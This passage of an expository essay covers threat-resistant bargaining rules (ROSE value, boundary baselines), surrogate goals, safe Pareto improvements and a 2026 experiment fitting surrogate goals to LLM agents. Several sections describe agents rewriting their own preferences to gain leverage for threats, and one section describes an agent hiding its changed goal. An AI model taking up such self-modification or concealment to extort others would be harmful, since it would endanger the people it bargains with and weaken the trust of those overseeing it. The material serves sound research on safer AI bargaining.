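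Bob's payoff depends on what he gains when Alice complies, so making the device ten times as harmful would not raise it. His CoCo value would be 35 with the same device, so the ROSE value reduces the reward without removing it. But a successor or delegate committed to punishing every response except one is such a device, and a capable agent would have most reason to build this kind.

The rule also fails to reward some honest work. Suppose a baker has made a loaf worth $5 to Alice and nothing to him. He can give it to her or throw it away. His best selfish payoff is zero, so the ROSE value has Alice pay him a cent, although the ingredients cost him $1. If they bargain before he bakes, she has to cover the $1. If there is only an even chance she will want bread, she can promise to pay $1 regardless, or $2 if she wants it. Either way he breaks even on average, but he never makes a meaningful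 profit.

This is the hold-up problem again, in a severe form. The ROSE value gives Bob 40 whether or not he can help Alice, so he wouldn't give up 5 to learn how.

The ROSE price also depends on how the game is described. If the seller can either hand over the machine or scrap it, and the buyer can only pay, the price is 20. If a sale requires both to agree on a price, it is 60. In the second version, the seller can insist on 100 and refuse to sell at any other price, which is itself a conditional demand.

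Bargaining without money may have several ROSE solutions, and Alice and Bob may favour different ones. One suggestion is for them to bargain over these solutions, with each party's worst solution as its new fallback, and to repeat this until little remains in dispute. Nobody has proved that this works in general, and an obstinate party could still hold out for its preferred solution.

All the ROSE solutions are at least as good for both sides as a coin toss whose winner picks the outcome, as long as the loser would not rather walk away. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (2008) uses a similar lottery as the fallback. If talks fail, a randomly chosen party picks the outcome but must break ties in the other side's favor. When two parties are dividing 100, each therefore expects 50 if talks fail, and a weapon that neither would want to use for its own sake doesn't change that.

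### Boundaries as a baseline

A rule based only on payoffs cannot easily pay the baker without also paying an extortionist. Suppose Bob can break a window worth $5 to Alice and doesn't care whether he does. His choice makes a difference of $5 to her and none to him, just like the baker's choice between handing over the loaf and throwing it away. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that, in general, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. A rule that ignores the zero point of Alice's utility scale, as the ROSE and CoCo values do, has to treat the two cases alike.

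The difference is that the loaf belongs to the baker and the window belongs to Alice. *«Boundaries», Part 1* (Critch, 2022) proposes using facts like these to choose the disagreement point. Critch defines a boundary as something that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border.

Critch starts by observing that a BATNA is not really fixed unless something protects it. When a business negotiation fails in the ordinary way, both sides go home, but someone who makes an unacceptable threat may be arrested. Each party can therefore affect what happens to the other outside the talks, and a constant walk-away price makes sense only if the parties have somewhere safe to go when they leave.

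To find the fallback, Critch first asks whether each party can withdraw behind a strong enough physical boundary. If not, a social convention may protect the boundary. Failing that, he asks whether the parties would have agreed, behind a veil of ignorance about what positions they would hold, to respect each other's boundaries.

The natural baseline for Alice and Bob is that Bob leaves Alice alone, so an equal split of the gains gives her 25 and him 65 whether or not he has the harmful option. The baker's baseline is an unsold loaf, so he gets $2.50, a profit of $1.50. The window-breaker's baseline is an intact window, so he gets nothing.

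Gauthier had proposed a similar baseline, which he called the Lockean proviso. It forbids a party from making others worse off than they would have been without any interaction, unless it must do so to avoid becoming worse off itself.

Boundaries don't rule out every kind of leverage. The firm that could halve an add-on maker's profit by choosing its own technology at random would stay within its boundary. If the baseline permitted any use of one's own property, that firm could demand payment. The ROSE value would give it nothing, because the firm earns the same whichever technology it picks.

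It may also be unclear where a boundary lies. Two AI systems that share a computing cluster might both claim the same processors, and states often bargain over where the border between them lies. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggests that a failed bargain may lead to another bargain with tighter, less comfortable boundaries, and then to further steps of escalation. If so, the parties need a fallback for each step.

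### When harm becomes what an agent wants

All of these rules give a different answer if Bob modifies himself. The next table shows how his payoff changes as the value he places on harming Alice rises. He ends up helping her in every row and the total is 90, so the figures are what he actually receives.

| Value Bob places on harming Alice | CoCo value | Equilibrium fallback | ROSE value | Fallback that respects boundaries |
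|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| 39 | 114.5 | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| 41 | 115.5 | 115.5 | 41 | 65 |
| 50 | 120 | 120 | 50 | 65 |
| 140 | 165 | 165 | 140 | 65, if something stops him from harming her |

A moderate edit gains Bob far less under the ROSE value than under the equilibrium rule. With a taste worth 50, he gains 10 instead of 55. But once the taste is worth more than 40, each further point gains him a full point under the ROSE value and half a point under the other two rules that respond to it. With a taste worth 140, the ROSE value gives him 140 and Alice −50.

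The ROSE value protects Alice from options that Bob doesn't want to use. But if Bob edits himself to want to harm her, harming her becomes the best outcome he can secure for himself, and under the rule she must compensate him for giving it up. The same edit defeats the lottery, which restricts only harm that gains the chosen party nothing.

The reward also favours extreme edits. If Alice refuses, Bob harms her and earns nothing, when he could have had 40 without the edit. So a taste worth 50 benefits him only if the chance of refusal is below 20 percent, but a taste worth 140 benefits him at any chance below about 71 percent.

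A boundary baseline does better because it doesn't depend on what Bob would enjoy doing to Alice. But if Bob values harming her at 140, he will not settle for 65 just because that is fair under the rule. He will walk away and harm her unless she has a shield or can rely on a court or other third party to stop him.

The baseline also does not prevent Bob from editing his preferences about his own affairs. If he comes to value being left alone at 60 instead of 40, his share rises to 75 and the ROSE value rises to 60. Alice could apply either rule to the preferences he had before the edit, if she had reliable records of them.

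### Why others would adopt such a rule

If Bob already has his weapon, he has an obvious reason to reject the ROSE value, since it gives him 40 and the CoCo value gives him 95. Parties have more reason to agree on a threat-resistant rule before anyone has armed, because they can then save the cost of arming.

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two parties who dispute some land. Each divides its resources between guns, which improve its chances in a fight, and labour, which it uses with the land to produce goods. They then settle peacefully under a bargaining rule they both know in advance.

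One rule gives both parties the same gain over fighting. Another, called equal sacrifice, makes both give up the same amount, measured from the best settlement each could get without leaving the other worse off than fighting would. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls between the two.

When the parties are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so the rules differ only in how much the parties waste on guns. They arm most when they split the gains over fighting and least under equal sacrifice, which makes equal sacrifice the best rule for both. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against threats can have real effects, even when everyone still arms to some extent. If the parties are very different, they may not prefer the same rule.

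The result depends on diminishing returns to land. If the parties could transfer payoffs one for one, equal sacrifice would give the same division as splitting the gains equally and would not protect Alice from Bob.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) considers countries that can trade with each other only if they avoid war. If two identical countries expect war and have enough resources for their preferred level of arms, each spends half its resources on arms. If they expect a peaceful settlement and the gains from trade are large, either equal sacrifice or an equal split of the gains can lead both countries not to arm at all, while the Nash bargaining solution always leads to some arming. If the gains from trade are small, the countries arm under all three rules, but equal sacrifice is best for both.

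A rule that ignores fallbacks can leave a player worse off than it would be without a compromise. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers agents that rescale their utilities to have equal variance and then maximise the sum. In one example, a player who would get 0 without a compromise gets −1 so that another can gain 3. The paper argues that a rational player would decline to take part. The ROSE value leaves no player worse off than its alternative if that alternative is its security level, but Alice's security level may be very low once Bob is armed.

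Agents that cannot discuss the rule beforehand also have to expect others to arrive at the same one. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues that this favours simple solutions based on plausible axioms, and solutions that economists have already found. The ROSE value is simple when only one side acts, but its formulas for several parties are so long that independent reasoners might well settle on a different rule.

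The case for expecting agents to converge on boundaries is stronger, since many physical and social boundaries already exist. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms* uses game theory to argue that it makes sense for agents to preserve them over time. But an agent that cares only about its own payoff would still need a reason to respect a boundary it could cross safely.

Parties that pick different rules can still clash. In the game without the harmful option, Alice would expect 50 under the ROSE value and Bob 65 under an equal split of the gains, but they have only 90 to divide.

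## Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

Parties that never agree on a fair division could still try to make failed talks less harmful without changing who gets the better deal. A principal could do this by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about.

### Moving the threat

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* illustrates the idea with an AI agent that makes a business owner's decisions. A rival says it will spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless the owner leaves the local market. Suppose the owner has already made his agent care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the rival spending it on the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead. This costs the rival the same and is just as likely to work, but if the agent refuses and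 the rival burns the money, the business is unharmed.

Alice can protect herself from Bob in the same way. If Bob harms her, he loses the 40 he would get by ignoring her. Suppose Alice has an agent bargain for her, and it minds Bob throwing away 40 as much as it minds Alice losing 100. Bob demands the same payment whether he threatens to harm Alice or to throw away the 40, and the agent refuses 20 percent of the time.

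| | Bob threatens to harm Alice | Bob threatens to throw away 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in (80%) | Alice −5, Bob 95 | Alice −5, Bob 95 |
| The agent refuses (20%) | Alice −100, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |
| Average | Alice −24, Bob 76 | Alice −4, Bob 76 |

Bob loses nothing by switching threats, and Alice gains 20 on average because refusals no longer hurt her. She still pays whenever the agent gives in, so she would be much better off if Bob made no threat, in which case she gets 25.

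When an agent edits its preferences to gain leverage, it values failure more highly, but its principal usually gets no more if the talks fail. A surrogate goal instead improves what the principal gets if the talks fail, without improving her bargaining position. Alice now gets 0 instead of −100 if the talks fail, but her agent still treats failure as if it were worth −100.

The agent has to hold the new goal, because Alice herself does not hold it. If she took over the talks after Bob had switched threats, she would rather refuse and get 0 than pay and get −5. Under the Nash formula, fallbacks of 0 would give each of them 45, less than the 65 Bob gets without any threat. If Bob expected Alice to take over, he would go back to threatening her directly.

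The agent must also give in equally often to both threats. If it gave in to the surrogate threat only 75 percent of the time, Bob would expect 71.25 from it and would prefer the original threat. Even if the rates are equal, he has no reason to switch to the surrogate threat. DiGiovanni therefore describes agents that let the threatener give up slightly less when using the surrogate threat. For example, Alice's agent could respond to a threat to throw away 39 as it would to a threat that required Bob to give up 40. It could also give in slightly less often to threats against Alice herself, but this could backfire if Bob hadn't noticed the surrogate goal.

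Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann published the first account in 2017, coining the term. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

### Choosing a surrogate goal

In Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an agent that fears death threats comes to care strongly about preventing anyone or anything from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Such spheres hardly ever occur, so the new goal rarely interferes with anything else the agent does. The agent could instead care only about spheres created to carry out a threat, but it would then need a reliable way to tell threats from offers of trade.

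The surrogate goal should have little to do with the original one. Preventing murder would be a poor surrogate goal for someone who fears death threats, because a single threat could target both goals. Baumann also suggests a goal that can be violated to different degrees, such as an aversion to spheres that increases with their size. A threatener who wants to raise the stakes can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

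Ideally, the new goal leaves threats exactly as attractive as they were. If it makes them less attractive, threateners may punish agents for adopting it, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal. If it makes them more attractive, the agent will face more of them. This balance is hard to achieve because how much a threatener loses by carrying out a threat varies between threateners and over time.

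The threatener may also know more than the target about how much carrying out each threat would harm the threatener, for instance by damaging its reputation. Baumann treats this private information as a key obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and builds a model around it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019).

Suppose half the people who might threaten Alice would lose 40 by harming her, and the other half would lose 10. If her agent responds only to threats to throw away 40, the second group will keep threatening Alice herself. If it responds equally to threats to throw away 10, both groups can switch to those threats without losing anything. But the first group now risks 10 instead of 40, so its average payoff from threatening her rises from 76 to 82.

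Doubt about the agent's goal can do just as much harm. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Alice is bluffing and that her agent would always refuse a surrogate threat. He expects the surrogate threat to work 72 percent of the time instead of 80. To make it as attractive as the original threat, the agent would have to respond to it even when Bob stood to lose only about 13. Alice could reduce his doubts by showing him the change, but once her agent has the surrogate goal, the agent has a reason to hide it because it invites threats. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it.

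Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would want to change its goals again. Because it now cares about the platinum sphere, it has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate or to delete the goal. Baumann thinks the agent could solve this by also coming to care about keeping its new goals. An updateless agent may not need to change its goals, because it can follow a policy of responding to surrogate threats.

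### Improvements that don't depend on a forecast

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. To know whether an agreement is one, the parties normally need to know what would happen without it. If two drivers playing Chicken each expect the other to swerve, neither would see a coin toss to decide who wins as an improvement. They might also claim to expect a win when they don't.

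A safe Pareto improvement, or SPI, avoids this problem. It is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves each at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term in 2022 for a more general and formal version of surrogate goals.

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) shows how to find safe Pareto improvements using assumptions about how different games relate. One natural assumption is that players ignore strictly dominated options, which are worse than some other option whatever the other side does. Another is that players treat two games alike if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of each player's payoffs. If every outcome of one game is better for both players than the matching outcome of the other, both should prefer the first game, even if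 they have no idea which outcome will occur.

Both assumptions seem reasonable, but people may not follow them. In some experiments, an outside option that nobody should have used still changed the bargain.

### A token game for Chicken

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) use token games, in which players make symbolic moves that have no effect by themselves. The players commit beforehand to particular actions and payments for each combination of moves.

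In the paper's main example, a game of Chicken, player 2 has a third option of conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 always does better by swerving, so conceding is strictly dominated and should not affect how they play. But the total of 8 is the largest available, so conceding becomes useful once player 1 can promise to share the payoff.

| Players' moves | Ordinary payoffs | Payoffs in the token game | What the players then do |
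|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5, so a payoff of 1 becomes 3 and a payoff of −9 becomes −2. This halves every difference between a player's payoffs but leaves their strategic choice the same. In the equilibrium where both players randomise, for instance, each dares one time in six in both games, while the average payoff rises from about 2.7 to 3.8.

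The players keep some risk of a real crash even though they could agree to avoid it. Suppose they replaced the crash with a payoff of 4 each. Daring would then be better whatever the other player did, so both would dare and get 4. A player who had expected to get 5 by daring while the other swerved would be worse off and have a reason to reject the agreement. So the threat of a crash has to stay bad enough that the players still face their original choice.

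Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show how players could avoid the crash entirely by involving an outsider. In a version of Chicken without the option to concede, both players get −9 if they crash, and the payoffs in every other outcome total 6. The players agree that if both make the daring move, they will take an outcome worth 6 in total, pay the outsider 24, and arrange payments so that each still ends up with −9. Before they play, they sell the outsider the right to receive this 24.

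If the outsider expects each player to dare one time in six, the right is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. The players split that price, which raises their expected total from about 5.33 to 6. But the outsider would profit if both players dared, so it must have no way to influence them. The players also mustn't learn the price before they play, since it could reveal how likely the outsider thinks it is that both will dare.

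### How often safe improvements exist

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 350,000 random two-player games. Each player had three to nine options, and every payoff was a random number between 0 and 1. The table also covers how the parties fare when they prefer different SPIs.

| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Games where each side gains but they prefer different SPIs | Share of its best gain a side gets under the other's favourite |
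|---|---|---|---|
| A single joint plan | 7.5% | 2.7% | 14% |
| New goals and options for their delegates | 6.4% | 0.2% | 46% |
| A token game | 9.0% | 3.2% | 15% |
| A token game, with the power to burn money | 10.6% | 3.2% | 14% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% | 8.3% | 9% |

Payments make token games useful far more often. They also raise the average gain in the players' total payoff across all games from about 0.05 to 0.15. But in 71 percent of the games where payments allow an SPI, only one player can gain. The other has no direct reason to refuse and no strong reason to take part, and it may hold out for a share.

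Giving delegates new goals is the method closest to the surrogate-goal approach. It works in few of these random games, but when it does, the parties seldom disagree about which version they want. Random games may be a poor guide to real disputes, whose payoffs have much more structure. Surrogate goals are meant for threats that would harm both sides if carried out, and such threats are unusual in games with random payoffs.

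### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues build SPIs from programs that can read each other's code, as in a program equilibrium. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default. It follows the default against a program that doesn't renegotiate. If both programs renegotiate, they compute what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep the original result.

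In the earlier scheduling example, if both assistants insist on their own principal's favourite time slot, the meeting doesn't happen and each principal gets 0. Suppose a third slot is worth 1 to each principal. If both assistants propose that slot after a clash, each principal gets 1 instead.

This doesn't encourage either assistant to cause a clash, because the third slot is worth 1 to each principal, the same as the other principal's favourite. If the third slot were worth 2 to each of them, an assistant might prefer a clash to giving way.

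The improvement can also fall well short of a peaceful agreement. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor AI. One always demands a 50 percent share, while the other demands 80 percent and will set off a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but after the demands clash, each tries to take over without using the device.

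The parties might propose different improvements and end up with the original failure anyway. DiGiovanni and colleagues reduce this risk by having each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule chooses an outcome from the overlap that cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other. Each program's set can depend on the other program, because adding an outcome that helps against one opponent might replace a better outcome against another.

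They prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player is willing to extend its set far enough to protect both of them from the worst failures. If both do so, each gets at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no alternative helps one player without hurting the other. In the scheduling game, this guarantees each principal a payoff of at least 1.

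The guarantee can be small. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would leave each with −30. Each country's least preferred efficient outcome is to give the other all the territory, which would leave it with 0. The theorem guarantees each country 0 instead of −30, even though an even split would give each 50. If failed talks left both countries with 0, the guarantee would add nothing.

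DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that these assumptions don't support any higher guarantee. A country that is confident the other will eventually accept its favourite division has no reason to offer anything better than this minimum.

The proof assumes that players don't expect to be punished for being willing to renegotiate. This seems plausible if punishment gains the other side nothing, but an agent that knows only whether its opponent uses SPIs might still bargain harder against those that do. DiGiovanni also reports that the published program has a flaw: it offers its improved fallback to any opponent that uses the same general kind of program, even one that renegotiates more aggressively in response. Making the offer conditional appears to fix this, but he has not yet confirmed that the revised argument works.

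### Whether bargaining power stays the same

An SPI can leave each party's demands unchanged but give the parties a reason to choose different demands in the first place. Suppose country A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war over territory worth 100, and the war would cost each side 15. A expects 45 from fighting and B expects 25. They could replace the war with a lottery that gives A the territory 60 percent of the time. A would then expect 60 and B 40, so both prefer the lottery to war.

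But suppose B would have offered A 50 to avoid a war. A would have accepted, because 50 is better than 45. With the lottery as the alternative, A does better by refusing, and B then expects 40 instead of the 50 it would have had without the lottery. The lottery leaves the bargain unchanged only if A keeps responding to offers as if refusing would lead to war, even though doing so is no longer in A's interest.

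The parties might also make bolder opening demands. Suppose A's demand for 50 always succeeds, while a demand for 60 fails one time in five. If failure leaves both sides with −30, demanding 60 gives A an average of 42, so A should demand 50. But if an SPI raises the payoffs from failure to 20 each, demanding 60 gives A an average of 52.

DiGiovanni describes two conditions that B might insist on before taking part. Participation independence means A makes the same demand it would have made if B hadn't taken part. Foreknowledge independence means A makes the same demand it would have made if it had known in advance that B wouldn't take part.

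Suppose A has to choose its demand before learning whether B will take part in the SPI, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will. Demanding 60 then gives A an average of 51, so A demands 60. A's demand doesn't depend on whether B actually takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But A would have demanded only 50 if it had known that B would refuse, so its demand violates foreknowledge independence.

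Once A has demanded 60, B expects 36 with the SPI and 26 without it, so B has a reason to take part. But if the SPI had never been available, B would have got 50, and the parties' total would have been 100 instead of 88. So an arrangement that improves every outcome once the demands are fixed can still leave B, and the two parties together, worse off than if it had never been an option.

B would do best to convince A beforehand that it will never take part. If enough agents reason this way, they may reject SPIs that could have prevented serious conflicts. DiGiovanni thinks the argument for participation independence is clearer, because under that condition B's decision to join cannot make A's demand worse. He leaves open whether agents also need foreknowledge independence. One advantage of this stricter condition is that an agent's demands against others who refuse to use SPIs are no more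 likely to cause conflict than before.

Adopting a surrogate goal before setting any demands may help, because Alice's agent would then choose its demands while caring about the surrogate threat and would have no reason to become bolder. If Alice settles the demands first, she may choose higher ones because she knows that a refusal won't hurt her. But adopting the goal early doesn't entirely solve the problem. A developer that expects its future AI to have a surrogate goal may already take greater risks when it trains the AI or makes other decisions. DiGiovanni credits Oesterheld with this concern.

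### Rival improvements and the justification gap

Parties that accept the idea of an SPI can still disagree about which one to use. In the version of Chicken where player 2 can concede, another token game adds 2 to each of player 1's payoffs and leaves player 2's unchanged. This is also an SPI, and so is the reverse, which adds the 2 to player 2's payoffs instead. If both players think a crash is unlikely, each may prefer the SPI that favours itself, and they would then need to bargain over which to use.

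If the players can agree to use some SPI and divide only the extra gains, the stakes are usually lower than in the original dispute. But one player may still hold out if failing to agree on the SPI means going back to the original game. In the random games where payments are possible, each side gets on average only 9 percent of its best gain under the other's favourite SPI, which suggests that holding out could be a serious problem. Splitting the gains by the Nash formula would give each side about 62 percent of its best gain, but the players would have to agree to use that formula.

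Oesterheld has identified a separate problem, which he calls a gap in the justification for surrogate goals and SPIs. As DiGiovanni explains, Oesterheld and Conitzer's original framework compares a new game with a default in which the delegates play the true game. The new game may be better for everyone than the default, but this does not show that a principal should choose it over every other instruction.

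For example, Alice averages −24 if Bob threatens her directly and −4 if he makes the surrogate threat, so the surrogate goal is a large improvement on her default. But if Bob can reliably predict her agent's response, she could get 25 by creating an agent that refuses all threats. The surrogate goal may therefore not be her best option, even though it improves on the default.

One possible answer is for Alice to adopt the surrogate goal first, then consider whether her agent should also refuse threats. If the refusal deters Bob, she gets 25. If it doesn't, and he still directs his threat at the surrogate goal, she gets 0 instead of −100. The order matters because a prior commitment to refuse might leave Bob no reason to switch his threat to the surrogate goal.

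DiGiovanni and colleagues try to close the gap more directly by finding improvements that apply to any program the parties might choose, including programs that make unusual commitments. Each party can then check whether adding renegotiation improves its preferred program, instead of comparing renegotiation with a single default. Their result still depends on the assumptions about punishment and on the repair to the published program.

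### Surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, published in April 2026, tests whether language models can respond to surrogate threats as they would to ordinary ones. The researchers used GPT-4 to help write 101 scenarios, then corrected and filtered them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money instead.

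The experimenters compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary threats.
- A three-step procedure asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into the matching ordinary threat, and respond to the translation.
- A variant of the three-step procedure used a model fine-tuned to make the translation.

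The three steps took place in separate conversations, so the model that chose the response saw only an ordinary threat, with no mention of surrogate goals. If it had known the threatener would only burn money, it might have refused because its user was in no real danger.

The main measure of error was the squared difference between how often a model gave in to a surrogate threat and how often the unmodified model gave in to the matching ordinary threat. The experimenters sampled each scenario 20 times. Fine-tuning had the smallest error, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The version with a fine-tuned translator also did better than the simple prompt, which had a much larger error. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure barely changed responses to ordinary threats, while the simple prompt changed them considerably.

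A surrogate goal could also make an agent behave strangely when nobody is threatening it. To test this, the experimenters wrote 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning for reasons other than a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5 points when models wrote out their reasoning and by more than 10 when they didn't.

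The experimenters also tested pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure generally did not make models more likely to give in to these, while the simple prompt had inconsistent effects. On standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, only the simple prompt substantially reduced performance. It lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, mostly because the model refused to answer more often, but not GPT-4's.

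The three-step procedure did best overall, because it matched ordinary responses closely and had the fewest side effects. But it did not work well with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that the experimenters had usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiments also used old models, mainly GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned in April 2024. Newer models may follow a simple prompt more accurately, but they may also be more likely to recognise that refusing a surrogate threat won't hurt their users. The results are therefore better evidence for keeping the response in a separate conversation than for how large the errors would be today.

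The experiment had a further limitation that newer models would not remove. Some models refused every threat by default, which would have made it easy to treat both kinds the same. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The experimenters wrote prompts to make the models' ordinary responses more varied and discourage them from giving in to pointless threats, so the results don't show how the models would behave in an ordinary negotiation.

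The models also could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, an agent could respond to threatened advertisements by preparing advertisements of its own, but there may be no matching response to a threat to burn money. And the scenarios fixed which threat the other side made. An experiment could test whether surrogate goals draw threats away from the user by letting threateners choose their target and check how the agent responds to each kind of threat.
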